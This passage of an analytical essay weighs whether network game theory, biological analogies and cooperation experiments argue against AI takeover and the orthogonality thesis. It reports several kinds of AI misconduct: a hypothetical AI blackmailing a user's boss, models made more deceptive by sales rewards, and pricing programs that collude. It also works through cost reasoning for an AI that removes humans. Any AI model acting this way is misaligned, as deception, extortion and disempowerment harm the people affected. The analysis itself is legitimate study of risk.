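In many real networks, a few members, called hubs, have far more links than the rest. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) simulated such networks in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* and found that cooperation survived under much harsher conditions than in a population where everyone meets everyone. Each player's payoff is the total from all its links, so hubs can earn a great deal, and their neighbours tend to copy them.

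Suppose a hub has 20 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, and the benefit and cost are again 5 and 1. The hub earns 50 − 20 = 30 if it cooperates and 50 if it defects, so defection looks better at first. But if all its neighbours copy a defecting hub, it earns nothing. If they all copy a cooperating hub, it earns 100 − 20 = 80. Cooperation did best when the hubs were also linked to one another.

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found the exact condition for any network under weak selection and death–birth updating. They trace each player's strategy back through the players it came from until two lines of descent meet. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average time back to that meeting for players at the two ends of a random walk of one, two and three steps. Selection favours cooperation if

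b(t₃ − t₁) > ct₂.

A cooperator competes for vacant positions with players two steps away. It receives help from its immediate neighbours, while its rivals receive help from theirs, who are typically three steps away from the cooperator. Cooperation spreads if the cooperator's neighbours are more likely to cooperate than the players three steps away, by enough to make up for the cost of helping.

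Allen and colleagues conclude that strong ties between pairs help cooperation most. In the example with six neighbours, cooperation failed because b/c was 5 and the threshold was 6. Now suppose each player has one close partner, with whom it interacts w times as much as with each of the other five. In a large population the threshold becomes

(w + 5)²/(w² + 5).

It is still 6 if w is 1, but falls to 64/14, or about 4.6, if w is 3. Selection then favours cooperation, although nobody has fewer neighbours than before.

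On other networks, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. One example is a star, where one hub links to everyone and the others link only to the hub, so t₃ equals t₁. Joining two large stars at their hubs reduces the threshold to 2.5. Players in this model average their earnings over their links instead of adding them up, which removes the hub's advantage in total earnings. The result for the single star therefore does not contradict the results of Santos and colleagues.

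Allen and colleagues also calculated the threshold for 1.3 million randomly generated networks. Selection could favour cooperation on 71 percent of them if the benefit was large enough. As the average number of links increased, cooperation became harder and eventually impossible. This is a problem for applying the theory to AI, since a software agent can easily maintain thousands of links.

### A game in which neighbours make things worse

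Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli showed in 2004 that restricting players to interacting with their neighbours can also reduce cooperation. They studied the snowdrift game, which has the same structure as the game between aggressive and passive AIs that Miller and colleagues describe. Two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Getting home is worth b to each, and clearing the road takes effort worth c in total. Suppose b is 6 and c is 5. If both drivers shovel, they split the effort and each gets 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. If only one shovels, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 6. If neither does, both get nothing.

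When everyone meets everyone, the population settles at a share of

1 − c/(2b − c) = 1 − 5/7,

or about 29 percent shovellers. On a square grid, Hauert reports, shovellers disappear completely once c/(2b − c) exceeds about 0.68, as it does here. A lone shoveller with four idle neighbours earns 4, while each of those neighbours earns 6 from it, so others copy them.

In simulations on EvoLudo, a tutorial site about evolutionary games, cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma form compact clusters. In the snowdrift game, players do better by doing the opposite of their neighbours, so cooperators form thin threads with defectors on both sides. The harm that spatial structure does to cooperation in the snowdrift game also depends on the updating rule, and it nearly vanishes with death–birth updating.

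### From networks to superintelligence

Arguments about AI usually rely less on these theorems than on the idea that intelligence itself comes from networks. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that every earlier leap in intelligence created a new kind of group rather than a better individual brain. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people build on knowledge without having to rediscover it, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with even more AI agents, and think a single godlike machine may never exist.

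Evans and colleagues want AIs with different values to check one another, as the branches of a government do. They don't claim that intelligent agents will come to share goals, and such checks would hardly be necessary if they did. In online discussions of AI, some people go further and argue that a superintelligence in a network would depend on that network, and so would have to keep the other members, including humans, in good health. One person suggested that a mind built from cooperating parts would see humans as something like kin, but conceded that this would not guarantee kindness.

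Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, also stress that agents depend on one another, but they expect problems because developers train AI systems against data and tests that do not react to them. Once released, the systems meet people, institutions and other AIs that do react. In one of the paper's examples, rival AIs make phantom restaurant bookings to secure seats for their users, and the restaurants' AIs overbook in response. Every system does its job perfectly, yet on a Friday night fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot eat out.

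Trivedi and colleagues argue that more capable systems may make this worse, because the more a system exploits a pattern in others' behaviour, the more reason the others have to change it. They reject the hope that cooperation will arise just because AI becomes more capable, since agents that need one another can still be stuck in a bad equilibrium. They recommend training AIs among others that adapt to them. If that is the right remedy, cooperation depends on how people build AI as well as on how intelligent it is.

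### Strategies, goals and copies

The theorems are also weaker evidence about AI goals than they may seem, because a cooperator in these models has no goals, only a behaviour that others can copy. A paperclip maximiser could copy that behaviour purely to make more paperclips.

A conclusion about final goals requires assuming that goals themselves spread from agent to agent. For example, developers might give each new AI the goals of the most successful existing ones. Under the right conditions, selection could then favour AIs that value their neighbours' welfare for its own sake. This would count only slightly against strong orthogonality in that environment because, as with the penalty for breaking promises, an AI could combine concern for its neighbours with almost any other goal.

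The way AIs multiply may not favour cooperation either. When a successful AI replaces its neighbours with copies of itself, this closely resembles the birth–death process, in which selection never favours cooperators. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* finds that cooperation needs a higher benefit-to-cost ratio when well-connected players change their strategies faster than their less connected neighbours. A superintelligence would probably be well connected and quick to change its strategy.

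Most of these models also fix the links in advance. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* found that letting players drop bad partners can help cooperation. But this protects people only if they can leave without serious loss. If one AI ran the only payment system, it could overcharge its customers without losing them. It could also choose partners that were easy to exploit.

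A powerful AI might not need outside partners. Evans and colleagues point out that AI agents can already split into copies, assign them different tasks and combine the results. They present this as evidence that intelligence is social, and it may well be. But the copies could all share one goal. A million copies of a paperclip maximiser could divide their labour, criticise one another's plans and form a highly cooperative society that did not need humans.

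### Language models as neighbours

Researchers have also placed language models on networks, mainly to see whether the models behave like people. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment in which people arranged in a ring kept cooperating when b/c was greater than k. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the conditions. With two neighbours and b/c of 6, GPT-4 cooperated more with random partners than with fixed neighbours, whereas people did the opposite.

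Those models are long out of date, but newer ones differ from people too. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed nine language models on a grid of 625 players. Two neighbours who both cooperated got 7 points each, a player who defected against a cooperator got 10, and all other outcomes gave a player nothing. The nine models cooperated at very different rates, although the network and the payoffs were the same.

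The researchers then tested Llama 4, whose cooperation came closest to people's, on a second network with hubs of up to 16 links. They also ran versions in which everyone got new neighbours each round. The table gives the average share of rounds in which players cooperated.

| | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 37% | 29% |
| Grid, new neighbours each round | 29% | 24% |
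| Network with hubs, fixed neighbours | 41% | 31% |
| Network with hubs, new neighbours each round | 32% | 36% |

With fixed neighbours, hubs had little effect on cooperation among either people or Llama 4 players, although in theory they should have increased it considerably. This may well be because the players did not simply copy whichever neighbour earned the most. People, for instance, adjust their choices to how their neighbours behaved in the previous round. Keeping the same neighbours increased cooperation among people on both networks, but among Llama 4 players only on the grid.

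The models in these experiments played a game in which they were instructed to earn points, so the results show nothing about final goals. They do suggest that the same network can affect different participants differently. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also found that versions of the same models altered to be much less likely to refuse requests cooperated at different rates from the originals. Anyone who wants to predict how AIs will behave on a network has to know how their developers trained them.

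### Needing a network and needing people

The claim that a superintelligence would depend on the network that produced it conflates needing that network to acquire abilities with needing it to keep using them. A castaway needed other people to learn language but can go on thinking without them. Similarly, an AI may owe its abilities to centuries of human writing yet not need anyone to write more.

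Evans and colleagues' own evidence suggests that a single system can supply some of the social interaction itself. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate among different perspectives before answering, and that encouraging this makes the models more accurate. This behaviour emerged when developers rewarded correct answers, without training the models specifically to debate. If good reasoning requires disagreement, a superintelligence might generate it internally, with every side of the debate working towards the same final goal.

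An AI would still need electricity, chips and repairs. If only humans could provide them, that would be a serious obstacle to an early takeover. But humans would lose this leverage once machines could do the work, as in Mohseni's analysis of trade.

Humans may also come to depend on AI, to the point where they can no longer manage without it. Trivedi and colleagues describe hospitals in which AI reads the scans. Junior radiologists learn from its annotations, senior ones lose practice, and both become worse at catching the errors that the AI misses. The doctors' confirmations then become training data for the AI.

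## Complex systems and analogies from nature

The theorems about networks hold for particular games and particular ways of spreading a strategy. Some writers argue more broadly from complex adaptive systems, which have many parts that keep adjusting to one another. Bodies, ecosystems and societies are all such systems, and cooperation is common in all three. These writers reason that if such systems naturally produce cooperation, a superintelligence living in one should end up cooperating too.

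### Cooperation as an attractor

The 2026 essay *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* applies this reasoning to artificial superintelligence (ASI) descended from today's language models. It accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is logically possible, but calls the orthogonality thesis "almost certainly wrong" as a prediction about such systems.

An attractor is a state that a changing system tends towards from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. According to the essay, cooperation is the attractor of complex adaptive systems, and ruthless maximising is a rare pathology. The essay argues that greater intelligence should strengthen the tendency to cooperate, because a superintelligence would foresee that exploiting everyone else may wreck a system it needs for its own survival. It concludes that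 defection works only for agents that can't see all the consequences. *Integrating Interdependence into AI Alignment* similarly argues that interdependence is an attractor for advanced intelligence.

The essay on attractor basins states more clearly than most arguments in this debate what would change its author's mind. It lists three findings: a language model with "genuinely alien goals despite being trained on human text", an explanation of how training could erase deep values but preserve abilities, and an experiment showing that "increasing intelligence in artificial systems correlates with increasing defection" when many agents interact.

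Even before any such experiment, game theory shows that the claim about attractors is too general. Suppose each AI in a large population plays the steel game every month with one lasting partner. A share x of the AIs cooperate until their partner defects and then defect forever, while the rest always defect. AIs gradually switch to whichever rule earns more. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rules earn these totals:

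| | Against a conditional cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **A conditional cooperator earns** | 30 | 9 |
| **A constant defector earns** | 14 | 10 |

Conditional cooperation earns more on average if

30x + 9(1 − x) > 14x + 10(1 − x), or x > 1/17.

The AIs all end up cooperating if more than about 6 percent of them start out as conditional cooperators, and all end up defecting if fewer do, so cooperation and defection are both attractors. The share needed is (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1), where δ is the discount factor, and the 6 percent figure applies when δ is about 0.9. The share rises to half the population when δ is 0.6, and cooperation is no longer an attractor when δ is 0.5 or below.

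In other games, cooperation is never stable. Suppose ten AIs fish in one lake and nobody can tell who caught what. An AI that overfishes gains 5, but the damage lowers every AI's payoff by 1, including its own. Each AI is better off by 4 if it overfishes, whatever the others do, so the population tends towards universal overfishing from every starting point. When all ten overfish, each ends up with 5 − 10 = −5.

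Each of these AIs may predict the ruin of the lake perfectly, but it also predicts that its own restraint would not save the lake. Foresight favours restraint only if the agent's own choice largely determines whether the system survives. A single dominant superintelligence would be in that position, but it would have a reason to preserve the lake only if it needed the fish.

The essay also argues that, because intelligent life appears to be rare in the universe, destroying humanity might mean an irreversible loss of complexity that no number of paperclips could offset. A paperclip maximiser could agree that the loss was irreversible, but its utility function gives complexity no value, so one extra paperclip would offset the loss.

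### Paperclip maximisers and cancer cells

Much of the essay's biological evidence comes from Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), Levin described agents by their "cognitive light cone", roughly the extent in space and time of the largest goals they can pursue. A single cell regulates things like its acidity and food supply. But when a salamander loses a leg, the cells near the wound multiply, build a new one, and stop when it is complete. The goal of building a leg belongs to the group rather than to any individual cell, and Levin thinks electrical signals between the cells hold the group together.

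Levin thinks a cancer cell has lost contact with the network, whereas the traditional view is that it is a cheat that stops cooperating and harms its neighbours by multiplying. On Levin's account, the cell's goals shrink to those of its single-celled ancestors, and it treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. The essay calls the paperclip maximiser the computational equivalent of such a cell, because it pursues one goal and ignores the larger system around it. If that is right, ruthless maximisers should be as rare among minds as tumours are among tissues.

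The comparison between a paperclip maximiser and cancer fails by Levin's own definition. In remarks collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Michael Levin’s*, he says that a cancer cell isn't more selfish than other cells but "just has a smaller self". A machine that plans to turn whole galaxies into paperclips has an enormous cognitive light cone, which measures how large an agent's goals are but not whether anyone else would like them. The maximiser does resemble cancer in leaving other beings out of its concerns, but this only restates that its goals are alien and gives no reason to think such goals are rare.

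Levin doesn't take cooperation among cells for granted either. In *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, he suggests that the better question is why there is ever anything but cancer. Part of the answer is that the body enforces cooperation. Scientific American's *How Evolution Helps Us Understand Cancer and Control It* describes certain genes as the body's cooperation police. One of them, TP53, suppresses cancer in humans, who have two copies of it. Some very large animals have more copies and get less cancer.

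Evolution also favours cooperation unusually strongly among the cells of a body, because nearly all of them descend from one fertilised egg and carry almost the same genes. A skin cell whose death benefits the body still helps copies of its genes reach the next generation. Humans and AIs have no such shared interest. Cooperation within a group also need not extend to outsiders. Solid tumours, for example, show signs of organisation and division of labour while harming the patient.

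If humans and AIs did merge into something like a single organism, that might not be good for the humans. In a passage reproduced in the nLab wiki's entry *Michael Levin*, Levin warns that when societies absorb individuals too completely, the goals of the whole move away from those of its members, who become as disposable as the skin cells people shed.

*From Cancer to AI Alignment* (Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin, 2026) compares misalignment to what economists call an externality, a cost that one agent imposes on another without agreement. Suppose Alice's loud parties are worth $20 to her and Bob's lost sleep is worth $10 to him. Bob won't pay enough to stop her, so standard theory treats the noise as something he has chosen to accept. By the same logic, he has chosen to accept everything else he doesn't pay to change, including the orbit of Mars. Lyons et al. propose defining an externality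 as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its cognitive light cone.

Alignment then requires agents to extend their light cones to cover one another's concerns. Lyons and colleagues discuss market mechanisms and other technologies that might achieve this. They also observe that humans are often badly aligned with each other, despite belonging to one species. Their version of the cancer analogy therefore treats alignment as a problem for engineers to solve, whereas the essay's version implies that alignment will mostly happen without intervention.

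### Wolves, bees, jellyfish and plankton

Kiel Brennan-Marquez looks at relations between species instead of cells. He grants that an advanced AI may have goals that conflict with ours, but thinks it unlikely to wipe us out or subjugate us, because powerful agents with conflicting goals seldom do this to each other. Their relations usually settle into one of three patterns:

- **Mutualism.** Geladas, a kind of monkey, let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young. Researchers think that the wolves keep other predators away and that the geladas' presence helps them find rodents, which are easier prey. Humans likewise protect bees because they pollinate crops.
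- **Avoidance.** Jellyfish sting people, but swimming away is much cheaper than exterminating them.
- **Indifference.** People pay almost no attention to plankton.

Brennan-Marquez expects greater ability to create new opportunities for cooperation as well as the power to do harm. He imagines a bee in 10,000 BC worrying that humans would one day be powerful enough to exterminate bees. The bee would have been right about the power, he says, but would have overestimated the danger. He also suggests that the main reason people don't employ ants is that they can't talk to them. If people could, they might pay ants to work in spaces too small for humans.

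In his view, catastrophes make up a "small, even negligible" share of relations between species. But he bases this largely on species that still exist. Suppose a powerful species meets 1,000 others, wipes out 400 and lives in peace with the other 600. Anyone who later surveys the survivors will find 600 peaceful relationships and no catastrophes. Humans have exterminated the dodo and the passenger pigeon, among many others. All the other human species that our ancestors met have died out too, although researchers still dispute why.

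The share also depends on which species one counts. Brennan-Marquez points out that people mostly ignore or avoid ocean species, which far outnumber the mammal species people have ever encountered. But most ocean species don't live where people want to build or farm. An AI that wanted land, energy and raw materials would compete with humans directly, so the better comparison is with animals whose forests people cleared. He concedes that human indifference has left many rainforest species much worse off, and that an AI determined to turn the Earth into a perfect sphere would probably doom civilisation.

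He also argues that the old patterns should continue because greater ability makes it easier both to eliminate a rival and to avoid or cooperate with one, so he sees no reason for the balance to shift. This overlooks what the stronger side would gain from eliminating its rival. Suppose the land that humans occupy is worth 30 units of resources to an AI, removing the humans would use 100 units, and working around them would use 10. Removal leaves the AI with 30 − 100 = −70 and avoidance with −10, so it avoids them. Now suppose the AI becomes so capable that each option uses a tenth of the resources it did before. Removal then yields 30 − 10 = 20 and avoidance −1, so it removes them. The AI's choice reversed, even though both options became easier by the same factor, because the value of the land stayed the same.

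Brennan-Marquez could reply that a more capable AI would also need the land less. He suggests, for example, that it might invent a better source of energy instead of seizing the electricity grid. If the value of the land also fell to a tenth, removal would yield 3 − 10 = −7 and the AI would keep avoiding humans. An AI with modest needs may behave this way, but a paperclip maximiser would use the new source of energy in addition to the old one.

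Some of the outcomes he considers acceptable would also count as disempowerment. He writes that an AI might domesticate humans, and that Bengal cats seem to have benefited from domestication. Chickens have generally fared worse, because the treatment of a domesticated species depends on what its owners want from it, and the animals have no say in that.

### What a comparison with nature can show

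In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, Morris (2025) defends comparisons between AI and living things, which people often dismiss as anthropomorphism. Engineers model AI systems on brains and train them on human knowledge, so Morris considers it special pleading to rule out every resemblance in advance. Morris also argues that humans tend towards zero-sum competition because they have to consume other living things. An AI does not have to, and one free of this bias might prefer negotiation to domination.

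Morris is right that a biological comparison can be evidence. It can prove that something is possible. For example, wolves and geladas show that predators and potential prey can coexist without caring about each other's welfare. A comparison can also suggest a mechanism to look for elsewhere. But we can't use it to estimate how likely the same outcome is for AI unless whatever causes the outcome in nature is also present in the AI case.

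| Relationship | What keeps the peace | When an AI would have a similar reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cells in a body | Shared genes, and genes that suppress defectors | Its success depends on the success of humans, and something can stop it if it defects |
| Wolves and geladas | Rodents are easier prey than young geladas | Humans give it more than it could take by force |
| Humans and bees | Pollination is expensive to replace | Human work is expensive to replace |
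| Humans and jellyfish | Swimming away is cheap | Working around humans costs less than removing them, after counting what removal would gain |
| Humans and plankton | The two rarely want the same space | It has no use for the land and energy that humans need |

None of these conditions follows from intelligence alone. Most are more likely to hold for a moderately powerful AI than for one that can do everything humans do, and at lower cost.

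Morris finds that living systems at every scale try to preserve themselves and resist control, and concludes that humans should negotiate with advanced AI instead of trying to contain it. Someone who believes in instrumental convergence could cite the same pattern as a reason not to build such an AI.

### The frame problem

Besides drawing analogies, Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that an intelligence that kept its knowledge separate from its values could not decide what to do in the real world. It would run into the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter.

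A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. This gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ different forms. Outside games and texts, the number of things that could happen next has no limit.

Animals cope because their values determine what they ignore. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before it has learned anything about poison. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and leaves most of the background unexamined. Heylighen thinks evolution produced an enormous number of such filters, which often conflict and which no single utility function could replace.

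Heylighen argues that language models get their filters from people. A model continues a text in ways that seem plausible given the writing it was trained on, and what people write reflects what they value as well as what they know. When someone asks a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, the answer will involve wire and machinery, but the idea of using human flesh will not come up. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

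He also imagines a company that forces an AI to maximise paperclips and nothing else. To remove every obstacle, the AI would need an endless list that includes rust, termites, lightning, software bugs and nesting birds. It would also need to work out how its remedies interact, since replacing wood with metal stops termites but the metal can rust. He thinks such an AI is extremely unlikely ever to become capable of exterminating humanity.

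The frame problem rules out any agent that works out the utility of every possible future before it acts, whatever its goal. A machine that tried to maximise human happiness by exhaustive search would get stuck just as quickly as one that tried to maximise paperclips. So the frame problem is no reason to expect good goals rather than alien ones.

An agent with a single goal also doesn't have to search exhaustively. If there are 30 possible moves at each step, a chess program that looks six moves ahead has 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences to consider. If it follows up only the three most promising moves at each step, it has 3⁶, or 729. To pick those three, it has to estimate which positions are good, and it can learn to do this from the games it wins and loses. This estimate is the kind of filter Heylighen describes, but it serves only the goal of winning. Lyons and colleagues note that the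 best chess programs pursue their goals much further into the tree of possible moves than humans can.

A paperclip maximiser could use filters of its own. Having more energy, more steel and fewer enemies usually leads to more paperclips, so it could favour plans that achieve these things without tracing every consequence. Broad instrumental goals such as acquiring power may well reduce the explosion of possibilities, because a rule such as "more energy is usually better" saves an agent from working out in advance what it will use the energy for. Heylighen believes such goals would make the explosion worse. The maximiser also doesn't have to remove every obstacle, just as factory owners can build factories without listing everything that could go wrong.

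Heylighen's best answer is that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, so shortcuts that work there may be useless elsewhere. A general intelligence may also need a vast amount of common sense that only evolution or human writing can supply. This is plausible, and it would make some ways of building an AI impractical. But common sense can serve goals that its source would reject. A con artist, for example, needs to understand very well what other people value. Armstrong's captive who counts sand at gunpoint uses ordinary human judgement for a goal that no human cares about.

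The argument is more convincing against badly specified goals. Heylighen is probably right that nobody can write down a complete utility function for what people want, because their values are too numerous, too dependent on context and partly unconscious. But a goal that fails to capture human values can still be clear enough to pursue. In the legend, King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, forgot to exclude his food and his loved ones, and had his wish granted as stated. Heylighen also warns that the harder an AI maximises one measure, the more loopholes it will find, and an AI good at finding loopholes does not seem paralysed by the number of possibilities.

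Heylighen's remaining claim is that language models absorb values along with knowledge. If they do, capability and goals are linked in the systems people build, which would count against the predictive version of the thesis. Only experiments on trained models can establish how strong the link is, and Heylighen's examples suggest that it has limits. He describes an AI that tries to save its user's job by finding material to blackmail the boss, and says that developers can prevent this with guardrails. If they need guardrails for that, a harmful step can seem plausible enough for a model to take. Developers also train models further by rewarding results, and in El and Zou's experiment, rewarding sales made models more deceptive.

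### AI trained for a world that doesn't react

Trivedi and colleagues also treat societies as complex systems with several attractors, but their account is much less hopeful than the essay on attractor basins. For them, the central difficulty with training AI on data that don't react to it is that the AI can be "self-undermining." This happens when the changes that most improve its score on past data worsen its results once people and other machines react to it.

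Their example of AIs that make phantom restaurant bookings can be put into numbers. Let θ, between 0 and 1, measure how aggressively an AI makes such bookings. Judged by last year's records, it secures 10θ extra tables for its users. Restaurants then respond by overbooking, and suppose that this costs the users 10θ² tables. The AI's score in training and its real result are

J_train = 10θ and J_deploy = 10θ − 10θ².

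More aggression always improves the training score. The real result improves only until θ reaches 0.5, where users gain 2.5 tables. At θ = 1, the records promise 10 extra tables and the users get none. Anywhere between 0.5 and 1, a developer who relies on the records will keep making the system worse while believing that it is getting better. In the paper's notation, the two scores' gradients, which point in the direction of steepest improvement, conflict:

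∇J_train · ∇J_deploy < 0.

Trivedi and colleagues prove that this happens under certain conditions. The others must respond in their own best interest, and their responses must change smoothly as the AI changes. The AI must be exploiting a pattern that lasts only while the others don't react, and their reaction must hurt the AI. The reaction must also be strong enough. For example, if only 4θ² tables were lost to overbooking, users would gain from more aggression all the way up to θ = 1.

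Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a more intelligent AI could reliably predict the reactions and allow for them. There are no data on how people respond to a kind of AI that has never existed, people change their behaviour when they know that something is predicting it, and the possible combinations of responses are too many to model. Still, businesses often allow for their rivals' reactions without predicting them perfectly. Better prediction would not make the AI cooperative either. A booking AI that foresaw everything would choose θ = 0.5, which is best for its own users, and the restaurants would still have to deal with phantom bookings.

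A new AI can also push a society from one attractor to another. In the earlier population that plays the steel game with a discount factor of 0.6, cooperation spreads only if more than half are conditional cooperators. Suppose 55 percent are, and developers then release AIs that always defect and make up a tenth of the enlarged population. The share of conditional cooperators falls to 0.9 × 55 = 49.5 percent, just below the threshold, so defection spreads. Eventually, both players in each pair earn 1 a month instead of 3. Removing the new AIs by then would not restore cooperation, because too many of the others would have switched to defection.

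Competition might eliminate AIs that behave like this, since users could abandon them and regulators could ban them. Trivedi and colleagues accept that selection can produce cooperation, but only where agents meet repeatedly, can identify one another and can punish cheats before they do too much damage. An experiment in which language models learned to cooperate used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which meets these conditions by design. Real AI systems often deal with strangers or through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or release them under another name. Even when cooperation is stable, it can harm others. Pricing programs that meet repeatedly can learn to keep prices high without any explicit agreement, at their customers' expense.

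Trivedi and colleagues don't dispute the orthogonality thesis. They think the concern about paperclip maximisers has merit but overlooks AIs that do exactly what their designers specified and still cause harm together. Their argument also offers no protection against a paperclip maximiser, because an AI undermines itself only if others can respond. Restaurants can respond by overbooking as long as they control their own tables, but an AI that took over the restaurants would not have to worry about their response.

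## Do more capable players cooperate more?

The essay on attractor basins says its author would reconsider if an experiment showed more intelligent artificial agents defecting more when many of them interact. Researchers have run many relevant experiments with computer programs, people and language models, and the results are mixed. More capable players are usually better at working out which choice benefits them most, so they tend to cooperate more when cooperation benefits them and often less when it doesn't. How much language models cooperate also depends heavily on which company trained them.

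### Tit for Tat

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited scientists to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, with the same payoffs as the steel game. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's move from the previous round. It also won a larger second tournament. The program that ran the second tournament has been lost, but *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reran the submitted strategies, which had survived, and found the same winner.

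Tit for Tat never outscores its opponent within a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. Over ten rounds against a program that always defects, it gets 9 points and the defector gets 14. It wins tournaments because two copies of Tit for Tat get 30 points each when they meet, while two constant defectors get only 10 each.

This is good evidence that cooperation can succeed, but it is little evidence about intelligence, since Tit for Tat was one of the simplest programs in the contest. Axelrod advised players to be nice, reciprocate, avoid envy and "keep it simple". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* points out that the 1980 tournament had only 14 entries and that Axelrod shared preliminary results with the participants, which may have influenced what they submitted. Nikoleta Glynatsi, Vincent Knight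 and Marc Harper later ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them. They still recommend being nice, but also being clever and a little envious.

### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson showed that a player can exploit opponents who respond sensibly to its play. An extortioner, in their sense, cooperates just often enough to make giving in the opponent's best option. In the steel game, it could cooperate with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only it cooperated, 7/26 after only its opponent cooperated, and 0 after both defected. Over a long game, the average payoffs then satisfy

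extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average − 1),

whatever the opponent does. An opponent that always defects gets 1. An opponent that always cooperates gets about 1.9, while the extortioner gets about 3.7.

An opponent that only learns which responses earn it the most will therefore eventually cooperate in every round and leave most of the gains to the extortioner. To do better, it has to understand what the extortioner is doing and hold out for a fairer deal. Press and Dyson compared this to an ultimatum.

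The biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin then studied generous strategies, which never earn more than their opponents. One such strategy always cooperates after its opponent cooperates. After its opponent defects, it cooperates with probability 1/8 if it cooperated in that round and 1/4 if it defected too. The table shows what this strategy and the extortioner earn per round in a long steel game.

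| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **An extortioner gets** | 1 | 2.2 |
| **A generous player gets** | 1.4 | 3 |

The extortioner outscores the generous player 2.2 to 1.4 in every match between them. But a player scores more by being generous against either type, so generosity spreads through a population of the two types, whatever their proportions. Stewart and Plotkin found more generally that generous strategies do well in large evolving populations. In their rerun of Axelrod's tournament, a generous strategy had the highest total score.

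Extortion fails in such populations because extortioners meet each other and players who don't give in completely. A single powerful AI might face neither problem. If it dealt only with people who gave in, it would average 3.7 a round, more than the 3 it could get from mutual cooperation.

### A tournament for dividing resources

The online post *Down with the Old orthogonality thesis, up with the New* uses tournament results to argue against Bostrom. It announces the results of *The Prices of Autonomy in Resource Division*, in which programs competed over scarce resources, much as Axelrod's programs played the prisoner's dilemma. The clear winner was a turn-taking strategy too complicated for people to follow without a computer. Hoarding strategies did badly against advanced turn-takers. The post concludes that intelligent agents would not converge on hoarding, and it challenges Bostrom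 to describe a hoarding strategy that would beat the winner.

Despite its title, the post argues against instrumental convergence, and so against the inference to catastrophe, rather than against the orthogonality thesis. It accepts that intelligent agents could have evil goals even if no instrumental goal were harmful.

A commenter objected that the players in these tournaments were all alike, while real agents differ in power, and that someone born "smart, strong, and Pharaoh of Upper and Lower Egypt" could do better by hoarding. In Salib and Goldstein's example, war destroys a fifth of all resources, so two equally strong sides do better by sharing. But a side with a 90 percent chance of winning can expect 72 percent of the original resources from war, compared with half from sharing.

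This objection seems decisive against using the tournaments to rule out hoarding by a superintelligence. Bostrom had already conceded that unlimited expansion may not benefit agents with rivals of similar power, so the results fit his account fairly well. The post isn't especially reassuring for humans either. According to the post, people will get an equal share only if they let computers tell them when to take their turn, and those who cling to their autonomy face an existential threat.

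### Intelligence and cooperation among people

The economists Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos looked for a link between intelligence and cooperation in people. They gave volunteers a reasoning test, put high scorers and low scorers in separate groups, and had the members of each group play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with one another. After each round, the game continued with a fixed probability, which works like a discount factor because players receive the next payoff only if there is another round.

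When the game had a 75 percent chance of continuing, high-scoring and low-scoring groups at first cooperated at similar rates. Cooperation then rose to almost 100 percent in the high-scoring groups and declined in the low-scoring ones. When the game was less likely to continue, the two types of group cooperated equally often.

The researchers later tried other games and found that intelligence matters most when players must give up an immediate gain to avoid a later loss. Intelligence made little difference in the repeated stag hunt, for example, where nobody gains by abandoning a partner who cooperates. High scorers thus seem to have cooperated more because they were better at seeing what they would later lose by betraying a partner, and they stopped cooperating when they had less to lose.

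Other research suggests that thinking can make people less cooperative in games they play only once. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak found that people who decided faster in such a game were more likely to contribute to a common project. They concluded that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect, a pattern they called "spontaneous giving and calculated greed". Researchers still dispute this interpretation.

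### Models that reason before they choose

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) looks for the same pattern in AI. In its public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them all or contributes them all to a project, which doubles the contributions and divides them equally among the four. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 200. But each contributed point returns only half a point to the contributor, so a player who cares only about their own points does better by keeping them.

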